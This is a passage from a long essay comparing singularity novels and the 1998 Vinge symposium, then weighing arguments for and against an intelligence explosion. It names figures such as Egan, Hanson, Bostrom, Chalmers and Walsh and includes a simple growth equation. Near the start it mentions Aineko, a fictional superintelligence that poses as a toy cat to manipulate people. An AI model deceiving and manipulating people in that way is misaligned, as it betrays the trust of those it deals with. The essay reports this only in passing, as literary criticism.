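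Readers disagree about how bleak *Accelerando* is. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, an online essay that collects many of the bulletins, considers the novel more optimistic than is realistic, but about as hopeful as a coherent story can be when many powers compete and no friendly superintelligence sets permanent limits. Stross insisted in the 2026 discussion that the book is not optimistic about technology at all. By the end, he wrote, humanity is extinct except as simulations or memories in "something arguably not alive".

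The dispute is largely about who counts as a survivor. In the ninth decade, the human population is either six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether one counts copies and simulations of the dead. Posthumans have rebuilt some people from historical records, and the guide on Saturn tells these people that they are reconstructions, with no right to the identity of the person they remember being. That seems fair, since the records must be full of gaps. Amber's case is harder because her upload began as a copy of her living brain, but Stross doesn't count her as a survivor either when he judges humanity extinct.

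Stross's characters can't agree on when the singularity happened, or whether it has, as Vinge had expected of a soft takeoff. Stross shows the greatest minds only from a distance, except for Aineko, the family's robot cat. Aineko turns out to be a superintelligence that keeps its furry body because people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a toy.

### War with the posthumans

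Humans have a better chance in *The Stone Canal* (1996), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. A company uses the uploaded minds of dead people as workers on a construction project in space. Some of them speed themselves up and become the "fast folk", who build a wormhole and then lose touch with reality. Others escape through the wormhole and found a colony on a distant planet, New Mars. The colonists keep the dead and the fast folk in storage and argue about whether it is safe to wake them.

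*The Cassini Division* (1998), known for the phrase "the Rapture for nerds", takes place mostly in the solar system in the twenty-fourth century. The descendants of the fast folk live on Jupiter. Their transmissions have made electronic computers too dangerous to use, so people rely on mechanical and chemical ones. The narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, belongs to an elite force that watches Jupiter and has comets ready to drop on it. When the Jovians seem to recover their sanity, some people want to make peace. Ellen believes that the Jovians only imitate consciousness and that killing them would not be murder. Contact ends in an attack, and the comets fall on Jupiter.

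Ellen's belief is convenient for someone who wants to start a war, and the attack does not prove it, since the Jovians may be both conscious and hostile. MacLeod makes it possible for humans to fight such an enemy by having the fast folk collapse soon after their takeoff, which gives humans generations to prepare. He therefore separates intelligence from good judgement, whereas many singularity stories assume that one brings the other. The humans are still lucky that these much faster minds do not deal with the comets in the first years of their recovery.

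MacLeod returned to the aftermath of a singularity in *Newton's Wake* (2004), where the trouble starts with a US Army AI.

### Humans as interpreters

Chiang (2000) imagines a quieter fate in a one-page story that *Nature* printed as "Catching crumbs from the table" and he later renamed "The Evolution of Human Science". The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no report of original research for 25 years. "Metahumans" now do all the new science and share it through digital neural transfer, a direct link between brains and machines. Journals can print only translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

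The metahumans began as human children whose parents chose a gene therapy that makes a brain compatible with the link. Doctors have to give the therapy before the embryo's nervous system starts to form, so nobody can become a metahuman later in life. These parents can allow the link and watch their child become incomprehensible to them, or forbid it and deprive the child of something like language. By the time of the editorial, hardly any parents choose the therapy.

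Human scientists have turned to hermeneutics, or interpretation. Some decipher metahuman papers, and experiments have recently confirmed their reading of some decade-old work on genetics. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work. The most speculative group studies metahuman laboratories from outside, including a huge particle collider under the Gobi Desert. They use a portable neutrino detector, which is also a metahuman device they don't understand.

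Critics in the story compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could already get European steel. The editorial replies that humans are not competing with metahumans, because there is plenty for everyone. It adds that humans might notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would gradually raise an adult's mind to the metahuman level. That possibility is a good reason for some research, but raising it also reveals how much the writer minds being left behind. The editorial ends by pointing out that the people who invented the technology behind metahumans were no smarter than the editorial's readers.

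4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on a physics blog, calls this picture of science "oddly familiar". Researchers already spend much of their time working out what other people's papers and instruments mean. Unlike the scientists in this picture, they can usually ask the authors, and can hope to do original work themselves.

### People as software

The Australian novelist Greg Egan lets people change their form completely while still thinking in ways a reader can follow. In *Permutation City* (1994), rich people pay for computer copies of their minds. These Copies run more slowly than biological people, so uploading lets them outlive their bodies without making them superhuman. On a simulated planet, insect-like creatures evolve, take up science and develop an explanation of their world that rules out its human creators. Under the novel's strange physics, their explanation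 becomes the true one, and the artificial universe where the Copies live begins to fall apart.

*Diaspora* (1997) begins about a thousand years from now. In *Piffle interview* (Farr, 1997), Egan says that by then most of civilisation has moved inside computers, though some software minds inhabit robots and some organic humans, whom he calls "fleshers", remain. When two software minds learn that a burst of radiation is about to strike the Earth, they borrow robot bodies to warn the fleshers and offer to upload them, but most don't trust the offer. After the disaster, the software minds set out across the galaxy to find out what caused it and where they might be safe.

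In a 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe, Egan said he wanted to show this world through an insider who finds it perfectly normal to be software and very limiting to have a body. Because the characters can copy and edit themselves, they have stopped worrying about whether they are real and worry instead about theoretical physics, which their survival depends on. They choose most of their own changes, as Stiegler's heroine does, but many of them were never human and had no old self to give up.

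### Who decides

The works differ on what becomes superhuman, how fast it happens, who chooses it and how much the reader sees of the result:

| Work | What becomes superhuman | How fast | Who decides | Does the reader see the greater mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Gentle Seduction" | An ordinary woman | More than a lifetime | She does, step by step | Yes, from inside |
| *Blood Music* | Colonies of blood cells | Weeks | One researcher, then the cells | Yes, mainly in conversation |
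| *Accelerando* | Corporations, AIs and uploads | Decades | Nobody; competition drives it | Mostly from a distance |
| *The Stone Canal* and *The Cassini Division* | Uploaded minds | Quickly, followed by a collapse | The uploads themselves | Only in its dealings with humans |
| "The Evolution of Human Science" | Genetically altered children | A few decades | Their parents | No |
| *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* | People who live as software, though they still think much like us | Centuries | Mostly each person | Yes, as the main characters |

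No society in these works decides in advance whether to create greater minds. Amber's election in *Accelerando* comes decades too late. Chiang's parents stop making metahumans, but each family acts alone, and the metahumans who already exist carry on without them. Unlike Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, none of these works has one machine take charge of everyone.

Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff because it would leave time for thought. The characters in *Accelerando* have half a century to think, and they see clearly what is happening, but they still can't stop it because anyone who holds back loses out to competitors who don't. Slow change does help Stiegler's heroine, because nobody is competing with her.

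### What Stross and Egan believe

Neither Stross nor Egan expects the future that fans of their fiction often hope for. Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* quotes Stross's 2011 essay "Three arguments against the singularity", in which he complained that readers of *Accelerando* took him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". He did not expect a singularity, though he admitted that he could not prove those readers wrong about it. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011), he predicted that people would live among "increasingly solicitous machines" that sense what they need and respond, with neither a hard takeoff nor a slow one.

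Stross has also warned against treating novels as plans. In a 2023 comment that the programmer Willison reposted on his weblog, he said that science fiction writers are entertainers, not futurists, and that rich technologists had mistaken a dystopia for a road map. Yet in the 2026 discussion he said that he wrote the opening of *Accelerando* in 1998, and that the direction of events was already obvious then. These remarks are compatible, because a writer can notice a trend without expecting it to end as it does in his story. But if he claims credit for what the book got right, he can hardly blame readers for taking it as a prediction.

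Egan is more confident about machine minds and less impressed by the idea of runaway machine intelligence. In 1998 he was fairly sure that conscious software would exist in his lifetime. He thought copying a particular person was much harder, and might take another fifty years after computers became powerful enough to run the copy, because someone would have to map trillions of connections between brain cells and measure the strength of each.

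In a 2009 interview with Russell Blackford for the magazine *Aurealis*, Egan discussed the idea of a "seed AI" that becomes all but omnipotent through recursive self-improvement. He agreed that this does not obviously break the laws of physics or logic, and that Vinge and others had made enjoyable fiction from it. But he thought that people who considered it overwhelmingly likely were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light". He was objecting to their confidence, and did not show where the process would fail or say how likely he thought it was.

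Egan was equally blunt about uploading. An enthusiast had told him that it was criminal for any intelligent person to work on anything else, because people who became immortal software would have no serious problems. Egan replied that if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the upheaval might cause more bloodshed than a normal century.

### Can people understand a greater mind?

Egan disagrees most strongly with the other writers about how far beyond us a greater mind could be. A bulletin late in *Accelerando* addresses the reader as a "little tapeworm". A tapeworm has about a thousand neurons and a human about a hundred billion, and the posthumans are supposed to be as far above us as we are above the worm. Broderick compares such beings to the angels in Rilke's poetry, so overwhelming that a person would die in their embrace.

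Egan thinks humans have already passed the threshold that matters. He starts from a result in computer science called Turing completeness. Once a computer can perform a small set of basic operations, someone can program it to do any calculation that any other computer can do, given enough time and memory. If he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks, his 1988 Amiga could do everything his 2008 iMac did except respond to outside events in real time. He suspects that minds are similar. Aliens with a billion-year-old culture might think faster and know far more, but people could eventually understand them, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

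Egan can therefore agree with Vinge that a dog would gain no human insight from a thousand years of thought, because a dog has not mastered abstract reasoning, while denying that there is another step of that kind above us. Computers have a last step of this sort, and very simple machines can take it. The idea of a last step is therefore not absurd, even though it might seem a remarkable coincidence for humans to have just taken it.

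Egan's argument is weakest where it moves from calculating to understanding. Someone could follow a greater mind's reasoning line by line, get the right answer and still have no idea what it meant. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Egan could reply that people understand long proofs by breaking them into parts, naming each part and thinking about the names. This works if every idea breaks into pieces small enough for a human to hold in mind. A notebook can store any number of pieces, but the reader still has to see how they fit together, and Turing completeness does not guarantee that.

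In *Diaspora*, some fleshers have altered their brains so much that they can no longer talk directly to other communities. A group called the bridgers make small changes to themselves so that each bridger understands the next, forming a chain between the extremes. The solution is appealing, but a person at one end has to trust a long line of interpreters. Chiang's humans have no such chain, and the editorial expresses the hope that someone will find a way to upgrade them gradually.

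Authors also have a practical reason to side with Egan. He told Blackford that people in the future may well have experiences we would struggle to relate to at all, but that there is not much point in writing a novel on that premise. In another 2009 interview, with David Conyers, he said he hated the word "transhuman" because it suggests something alien and incomprehensible. The essay on *Accelerando* makes a similar allowance for Stross because he was trying to tell a story that humans could follow. The number of intelligible posthumans in fiction is therefore not evidence of how intelligible real ones would be.

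Even if Egan is right in principle, patience may not be enough. Stross describes minds a trillion or more times as complex as humanity. If such a mind only thought a trillion times faster than a person, a person would need about 32,000 years to follow one second of its thought. Chiang's scholars do what Egan recommends and make progress, but on papers that are already ten years old. The refugees on Saturn might also come to understand Economics 2.0 with a large enough notebook, but they might still lose everything the first time they traded in it.

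## Is the world after a singularity unknowable?

Egan's view that people could eventually understand any mind conflicts with Vinge's view that we would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand us, a comparison he liked to make. Vinge thought we could therefore know nothing of the world posthumans made. Robin Hanson organised the 1998 exchange between Vinge and his critics to test this and other claims.

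### The 1998 symposium

Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, announced that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words each. Thirteen did, including Hanson himself. The others were the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge replied to each in writing. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians' mailing list. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, reprinted the comments of eight participants.

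Hanson's list of invitees in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* also names I. J. Good, Gunther Stent, Hans Moravec and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, none of whom commented. Most of the commenters were already sympathetic to radical technology, so Vinge faced few critics who thought the whole subject absurd.

Hanson asked specifically about Vinge's concept because he was tired of a singularity that "becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky objected that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, and said his own question was about "Earth's Singularity". A selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) includes Yudkowsky's mock-biblical history of the debate, in which "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it".

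Vinge noticed that the critics of 1998 mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human.

### Several claims under one name

Bostrom found three claims in Vinge's writing: verticality (near-vertical progress), superintelligence, and unpredictability. Unpredictability is the claim that we know little about the world after a singularity and cannot know more. Suppose that progress shoots up and superhuman minds appear, but people can roughly foresee what those minds will do. Bostrom asked whether we should then say that no singularity had happened, or that one had happened but Vinge had misjudged its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but thought people should settle it to avoid talking past one another. Some later writers settled it by dropping unpredictability.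 In *The Singularity*, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. His definition leaves open whether anyone can foresee the result.

Sandberg divided the subject differently, into three meanings that Broderick passed on to the group: the Transcension into something unknowable, the Inflexion Point where progress slows, and the Prediction Horizon, or Wall. Broderick noted that the Wall resembles the Transcension only because of our ignorance. Someone may be unable to predict what happens after a certain date even if nothing godlike happens then. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because believers tend to end the discussion by saying that nobody can predict anything, and then feel helpless.

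Nielsen thought Vinge's conception depended on three hypotheses:

- **Dominant AI:** within a few decades, AIs will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- **Incomprehensibility:** once that happens, people will not be able to make predictions.
- **Defeatism:** new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict is pointless.

Nielsen found the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic. He also pointed out that prediction does not require certainty, only considering some futures more probable than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. If the future were completely unpredictable, we would have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another, and Nielsen thought it ridiculous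 to claim this about a world with dominant AI.

### Do we lack something, as goldfish do?

Vinge never set out the goldfish argument step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Posthuman minds will exceed ours by as much as ours exceed a goldfish's.
2. No mind can understand another that far above it.
3. People cannot predict what a mind will do unless they understand it.
4. Posthuman minds will determine what happens in the world.

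Hanson argued against the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with no creature able to understand another far enough above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and much more restricted ones. He thought the best new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but saw no reason why someone could not explain those concepts to us. He cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work as an example of how fast people can learn.

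Sullivan's comment anticipated Egan's argument about Turing completeness. He imagined a Power, like those in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, that finds our most advanced theorems obvious because they are built into its brain. Dogs probably have a few numbers built in too and cannot get beyond them, whereas people have reasoned their way to infinite numbers of different sizes. A Power born with a grasp of such numbers would be spared a lot of study, but it would not know anything that we could not learn. Sullivan compared the gap between us and a Power to that between an old computer chip and a newer one. A difference in kind would be more like the gap between a computer and a wristwatch, and he thought that believing in such a gap above us was a matter of faith, though he added that he might never know if he was wrong.

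One weakness in Hanson's defence of general-purpose thought is his claim that even some "really stupid" computer intelligences could understand almost anything people explained to them in enough detail. He added that Cyc, a large hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, needed much less explanation. But such a program may grasp no more than the man in Searle's Chinese room. If that counts as understanding, people could probably understand posthumans too, but only in this weak sense, which Vinge could accept without giving up much of his position.

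Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and he offered a picture of superhumanity that supports Hanson's view. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. A superhuman might likewise have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, but far better "intuition", supplied by vast unconscious systems that coordinate enormous amounts of information. We could talk to such a being and follow its decisions, though neither we nor the being could say where its intuitions came from.

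Sullivan replied that we already live with something similar. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and a chief executive makes decisions based on more processing than any individual could do. He compared the West to the High Beyond in Vinge's novel because Westerners are much like people elsewhere but belong to larger and more flexible organisations. By this standard, the singularity had already happened or was under way. The comparison shows that people can work with systems too complex for any one of them to understand. But an aeroplane divides into parts that single engineers can understand, and a posthuman mind might not.

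### Predicting without understanding

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, started from a comparison even less flattering than Vinge's. He argued that if posthumans are to us as we are to insects, we may still be able to predict them in some respects (Finney 1998). Insects probably do not understand anything, but their instincts contain a simple model of the world that often works on people. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal and a possible threat, which is correct often enough to be useful. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without any idea of what humans are thinking.

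This is a good reply to the claim that we could predict nothing, but it isn't very reassuring. Insects have these instincts because over many generations the ones with worse instincts died. People meeting posthumans for the first time would have no such preparation. The insects' instincts also fail when humans do something new. A cockroach that avoids shoes cannot foresee insecticide, which may matter more to it than anything else people do.

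Chess gives a clearer example of how someone can predict a result without understanding the thinking behind it. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, of

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Suppose a club player rated 1,500 faces a grandmaster rated 2,700. With a 1,200-point difference, the grandmaster's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.001), or about 0.999. The club player can't reliably predict the grandmaster's next move, because if he could, he would play like a grandmaster. He may not even understand the winning move after seeing it. Yet he can be almost certain that he will lose. He would be even surer of losing to a stronger opponent, although he would understand less of the play.

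The club player can make this prediction because he knows the grandmaster wants to win. If a brilliant stranger moved the pieces for some unknown purpose, the club player could predict only that the stranger would probably achieve it. To predict posthumans in the same way, people would need to know something about their goals.

Bostrom thought some features of the world after a singularity might be predictable. He argued that people will create the first superhuman minds, or become them, and so should be able to influence what those minds value. Advanced technology would then let the minds reshape the world to suit those values. This led him to the "track hypothesis", which holds that there may be a fairly small number of values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. For each value, there is a state of the world that maximises it, and once events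 start towards one of these states, they will inexorably reach it. A forecaster would need only to identify a superintelligence's values, not to follow its reasoning.

Bostrom recognised that this would leave a lot unknown. Someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do so, and would have no idea how it felt to live in the resulting world. In that sense, he said, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. His argument also assumes that the makers do not give the machine values they didn't intend. An outsider can't be sure of this, and if the makers did make that mistake, their own values would be a poor guide to what the machine would do.

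Some of Bostrom's other predictions do not depend on knowing a superintelligence's particular goal. He expected it to start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing agents, if there were several. Vinge had suggested that we see no sign of alien civilisations because they are too strange to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, arguing that a civilisation spreading through space should be noticeable however strange its thoughts are.

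He also pointed out that if nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. The strong claim could still be true, however discouraging, but Vinge could not consistently hold it while hoping for a slow transition because a slow one would be safer. Vinge seems to have accepted the practical point. In his reply to Hanson, he wrote that if there is a soft takeoff, speculating about superhumans will be "a matter of life and death".

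### Would their world be our world?

Even if we couldn't predict posthumans, we might still be able to predict much of our own future. Nielsen observed that very intelligent people do not always seek power; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly need different things. If superhuman minds occupied a niche that people hardly use, human life might continue much as before and be as predictable as it is now.

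Benford expected friction to have a similar effect. He argued that nothing works perfectly, and that a small group that went beyond our view would still have to deal with the rest of humanity to get physical supplies. Vinge thought such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. He preferred the comparison with bacteria, and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. But he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck here with us.

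Vinge added that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as a mind, and might take it for a force of nature, like the Zones in his novel. He did not mention that people might then learn to predict its behaviour without understanding it, just as sailors used the tides for centuries before anyone could explain them. Those predictions might work at least until the mind changed its behaviour.

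### What no mind can do

Nielsen's most original argument was that people can learn what posthumans will *not* do. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so faster-than-light signals are very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982 two groups of physicists showed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts known since the 1920s. Physicists took more than fifty years to notice this consequence, which suggests that existing theories may imply many other undiscovered limits on future technology.

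Some limits come from mathematics. Nielsen's example is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit specified by a short description. If the description numbers the circuit's gates with 300 binary digits, there can be 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is too many to work through one at a time, and theorists have proved that no general method can solve the problem efficiently on an ordinary computer. Nielsen extended the conclusion to quantum computers and thought it likely to hold for later kinds of computer too.

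These examples persuaded Vinge that some clear goals are unattainable. He recalled having claimed, perhaps through one of his characters, that posthumans could achieve any goal that a human could state and objectively check.

Later work has identified more limits. Scientific American describes a proof by the computer scientist David Wolpert that in any universe, whatever its laws, there are facts that its inhabitants can't learn by experiment or predict by computation. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that physicists have found undecidability in collections of quantum particles and in swirling fluids. Prediction fails in a chaotic system because small errors in measuring the present grow quickly, but in an undecidable system even perfect knowledge of the present is not enough. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites writers who conclude from the complexity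 of the environment that intelligence itself has limits.

Such limits make superhuman minds less godlike, but they don't make the future much easier to foresee. Nielsen conceded that physics and computer science are little help with the social, political and economic questions that most people care about. Undecidability supports the case for unpredictability, but not in the way Vinge needed, because it is already present in our world and would affect posthumans too. One contributor to the list had noted in July 1998 that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898 and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998. Hanson similarly thought that our view of the future fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a wall.

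### What Vinge kept

Vinge had never treated the future as completely unknowable. With his replies he enclosed a short essay from 1996, "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?". In it, he says that the posthuman era is in a sense beyond human knowing, then describes billions of linked minds, many of them superhuman, that would merge and separate as their tasks required. They would compete as bacteria and companies do, but the losers' knowledge would survive, and the losers themselves would often continue to take part. Vinge called this, with a smiley, "one possible flavor of unknowability".

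Hanson wrote on 7 September that he found it hard to object to Vinge's milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and then discussed how soon and how fast the change would come. He said most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world beyond our imagination within a billion years. Vinge thought a few decades were enough to create such minds and a few years were enough for them to transform the world.

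On 16 September, Vinge repeated the milder claim to the list and added that it left the form of the posthuman world "not at all specified or restricted". He enjoyed speculating about that form, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. Hanson gave up the same day, in a message that began "O.K. Uncle", and said he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept was specific enough to discuss. He now thought that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge had dramatic opinions about dates and speed but would not elaborate on or defend them.

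Hanson's complaint about speed was fair, but the milder claim still makes a definite prediction. A good engineer from 1850 could probably have learned how a radio works in a few years of study. If posthuman technology is qualitatively harder to understand, no amount of study would let a good engineer of today catch up. Hanson's comment implies that study would be enough. Neither man had evidence to settle the disagreement.

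In his last contribution to the exchange, on 19 September, Vinge discussed people who would themselves change. Chislenko had preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer and moves with the observer. Another member of the list, Michael Lorrey, argued that nobody would ever reach the singularity, since people whose intelligence grew would also see further ahead. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would think of it as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" partly because he doubted that such a person would still be the same person. He wrote that a child includes the embryo it grew from, but the change is too large for us to think of the child as an improved embryo. However, an embryo has no plans or memories to preserve, whereas a person who changed gradually might remember every stage, as the woman in "The Gentle Seduction" does.

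## Would machines that improve themselves keep speeding up?

Hanson and Vinge ended their exchange without agreeing on how fast superhuman minds would change the world. The answer depends largely on whether machines that improve themselves would also get faster at doing so. Many writers of singularity fiction assume they would. Clemmensen's student, for example, goes from one clever program to a collection of companies in less than a day, because each improvement shortens the wait for the next.

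Such stories assume that intelligence is a single quantity, so that one mind can have twice as much of it as another. They also assume that a more intelligent mind improves minds faster, and that further improvements do not become hard enough to cancel out this advantage.

### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple equation shows how much depends on the difficulty of further improvements. Let *I* be the intelligence of the best machine and *t* the time in years:

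d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*k*

The left-hand side is the speed at which intelligence grows. The constant *c* sets the pace at the start, and the exponent *k* measures the strength of the feedback. Each time intelligence doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of 2^*k*, which is four if *k* is 2, two if *k* is 1 and about 1.4 if *k* is 0.5. So *k* combines the benefit of having cleverer researchers with the cost of facing harder problems. If *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 a year, the results are:

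| *k* | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | Infinite | – | Just under 10 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 69 years |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4.0 | About 610 years |

With *k* = 2, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), which becomes infinite at year 10, although real machines would reach a physical limit first. With *k* = 1, growth is exponential and *I* never becomes infinite. With *k* = 0.5, the machines still improve themselves and speed up, but their growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year at the start to under 7 per cent by year 10. Recursive self-improvement can therefore continue for centuries without an explosion.

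The curves also look alike at first. After two years, intelligence has reached 1.25, 1.22 or 1.21, depending on *k*, so it would be hard to tell from two years of measurements which curve the machines were on. An exponent only slightly above 1 takes a long time to matter. With *k* = 1.1, intelligence doesn't become infinite until year 100.

The equation also needs a unit of intelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Even the explosion with *k* = 2 becomes a straight line if one plots 1 − 1/*I*, which rises by exactly 0.1 a year. The choice of scale does not change what the machines can do, but it means that a graph of test scores alone cannot show whether intelligence is exploding.

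### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Yudkowsky gave the feedback its most dramatic form in 1996, when he was still a teenager. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes the passage and traces the idea to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose computing speeds double every two years because engineers put in two years of work. When machines as capable as the engineers take over, the next doubling takes two years as before. But the machines then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year, the following two in six months, and so on:

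2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, or into about 2.9 years if the machines used each gain immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling. This is the equation with *k* = 2, since faster machines do more work each year and the same amount of work adds more speed. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, considers it the most compelling argument for a singularity. He remarks that Moore's law then in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

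The series counts only the time spent thinking. After twenty doublings, the machines run a million times faster than at the start, and the next doubling has to take one minute, including designing, manufacturing and installing new chips. If one of the original two years is instead spent on manufacturing and testing, which do not speed up, the intervals are 24 months, 18 months, 15 months and so on, and never fall below a year. Progress ends up twice as fast but stays exponential.

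The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. But chip makers kept hiring more engineers and spending more money to maintain the trend, so the work behind each two-year doubling was growing.

Still, economic growth has sped up before. Hutter cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson argued that if superhuman machines brought another such jump, the economy might double every month or even every week. Three growth rates are a weak basis for a forecast, and both earlier jumps led to a new steady rate rather than continued acceleration. But they show that growth can stay at one rate for thousands of years and then speed up.

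### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion in 2010 in a form that other philosophers could examine step by step. He uses "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
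2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from doing what they are able to do. A war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that lack of interest is the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one.

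Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, one they can improve to get more intelligent results. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because better parenting doesn't lead to superhuman children. A learning program seems more promising, since researchers can give it a better algorithm or more to learn from.

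The third premise restates Good's argument and makes its unstated condition explicit. An increase in intelligence has to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, fifty generations multiply intelligence by 117. The condition does not specify how long a generation takes, though, and with ten years between generations the same increase would take five centuries.

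Chalmers's argument requires only that machines can use some ability to increase that same ability, and that other abilities people care about rise with it. Intelligence does not have to be a single quantity. Hutter thinks this cleverly avoids having to define intelligence, but complains that it gives little idea of what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like.

### Harder problems

In the 1998 exchange, Hanson questioned whether the gains would continue. Anyone who wants to improve a mind will make the easy improvements first. The improved mind is better at making further improvements, but those that remain are harder, and its added ability may not be enough.

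Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gives a simple example of such diminishing returns. Suppose a machine with an intelligence of 1 adds a half in its first round of improvements, a quarter in the next and an eighth in the one after that. It can improve itself for ever without reaching 2. Yudkowsky uses the same halving series, but he halves the time each step takes rather than the gain, so speed becomes infinite in four years.

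Progress may also slow because the subject matter gets harder. Walsh quotes Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, who argue that the more scientists learn about natural systems such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They call this the "complexity brake". Like Nielsen, Walsh also points to problems in which the work grows much faster than computing power. If every extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items. Walsh admits that this matters less in practice, because programs often find good solutions without finding the best one, but he thinks some problems will be too hard even for approximate methods.

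Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing was not many times more intelligent than an average person by most measures, but he helped invent the computer, and an average person would have produced nothing comparable. This is a fair answer to the claim that returns must diminish, but Turing also worked when the basic ideas of computing could still be discovered. An equally gifted person today might spend a career making a small improvement to one chip.

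A better reply is that new methods create new easy gains, as each new technology does in Broderick's succession of S-curves. An explosion also doesn't have to go on forever to matter. Hutter thinks that reaching the distant physical limits of computing would be enough to transform the world.

### Other people and other skills

Max More accepted that superhuman minds might speed up progress, but expected a "surge" rather than a singularity. However fast such minds thought, they would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and get the cooperation of slower people and organisations. His argument seems right for fields such as medicine, where a trial of an anti-ageing drug might take decades however clever its designers were. It is less convincing for AI research, because the experiments are computer programs and many laboratories already have rich investors. But even in AI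 research, the largest experiments need expensive chips, and a researcher with ten times as many ideas can't test them all without more chips.

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. People learn particular skills much more easily than they learn how to learn. By 2016, neural networks had made dramatic progress in recognising speech, but this had not helped them design better neural networks. Good and Chalmers could reply that the machines they describe are by definition better than people at all intellectual work, including designing better machines. Walsh's objection is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that such machines will soon follow ones that are good at ordinary tasks.

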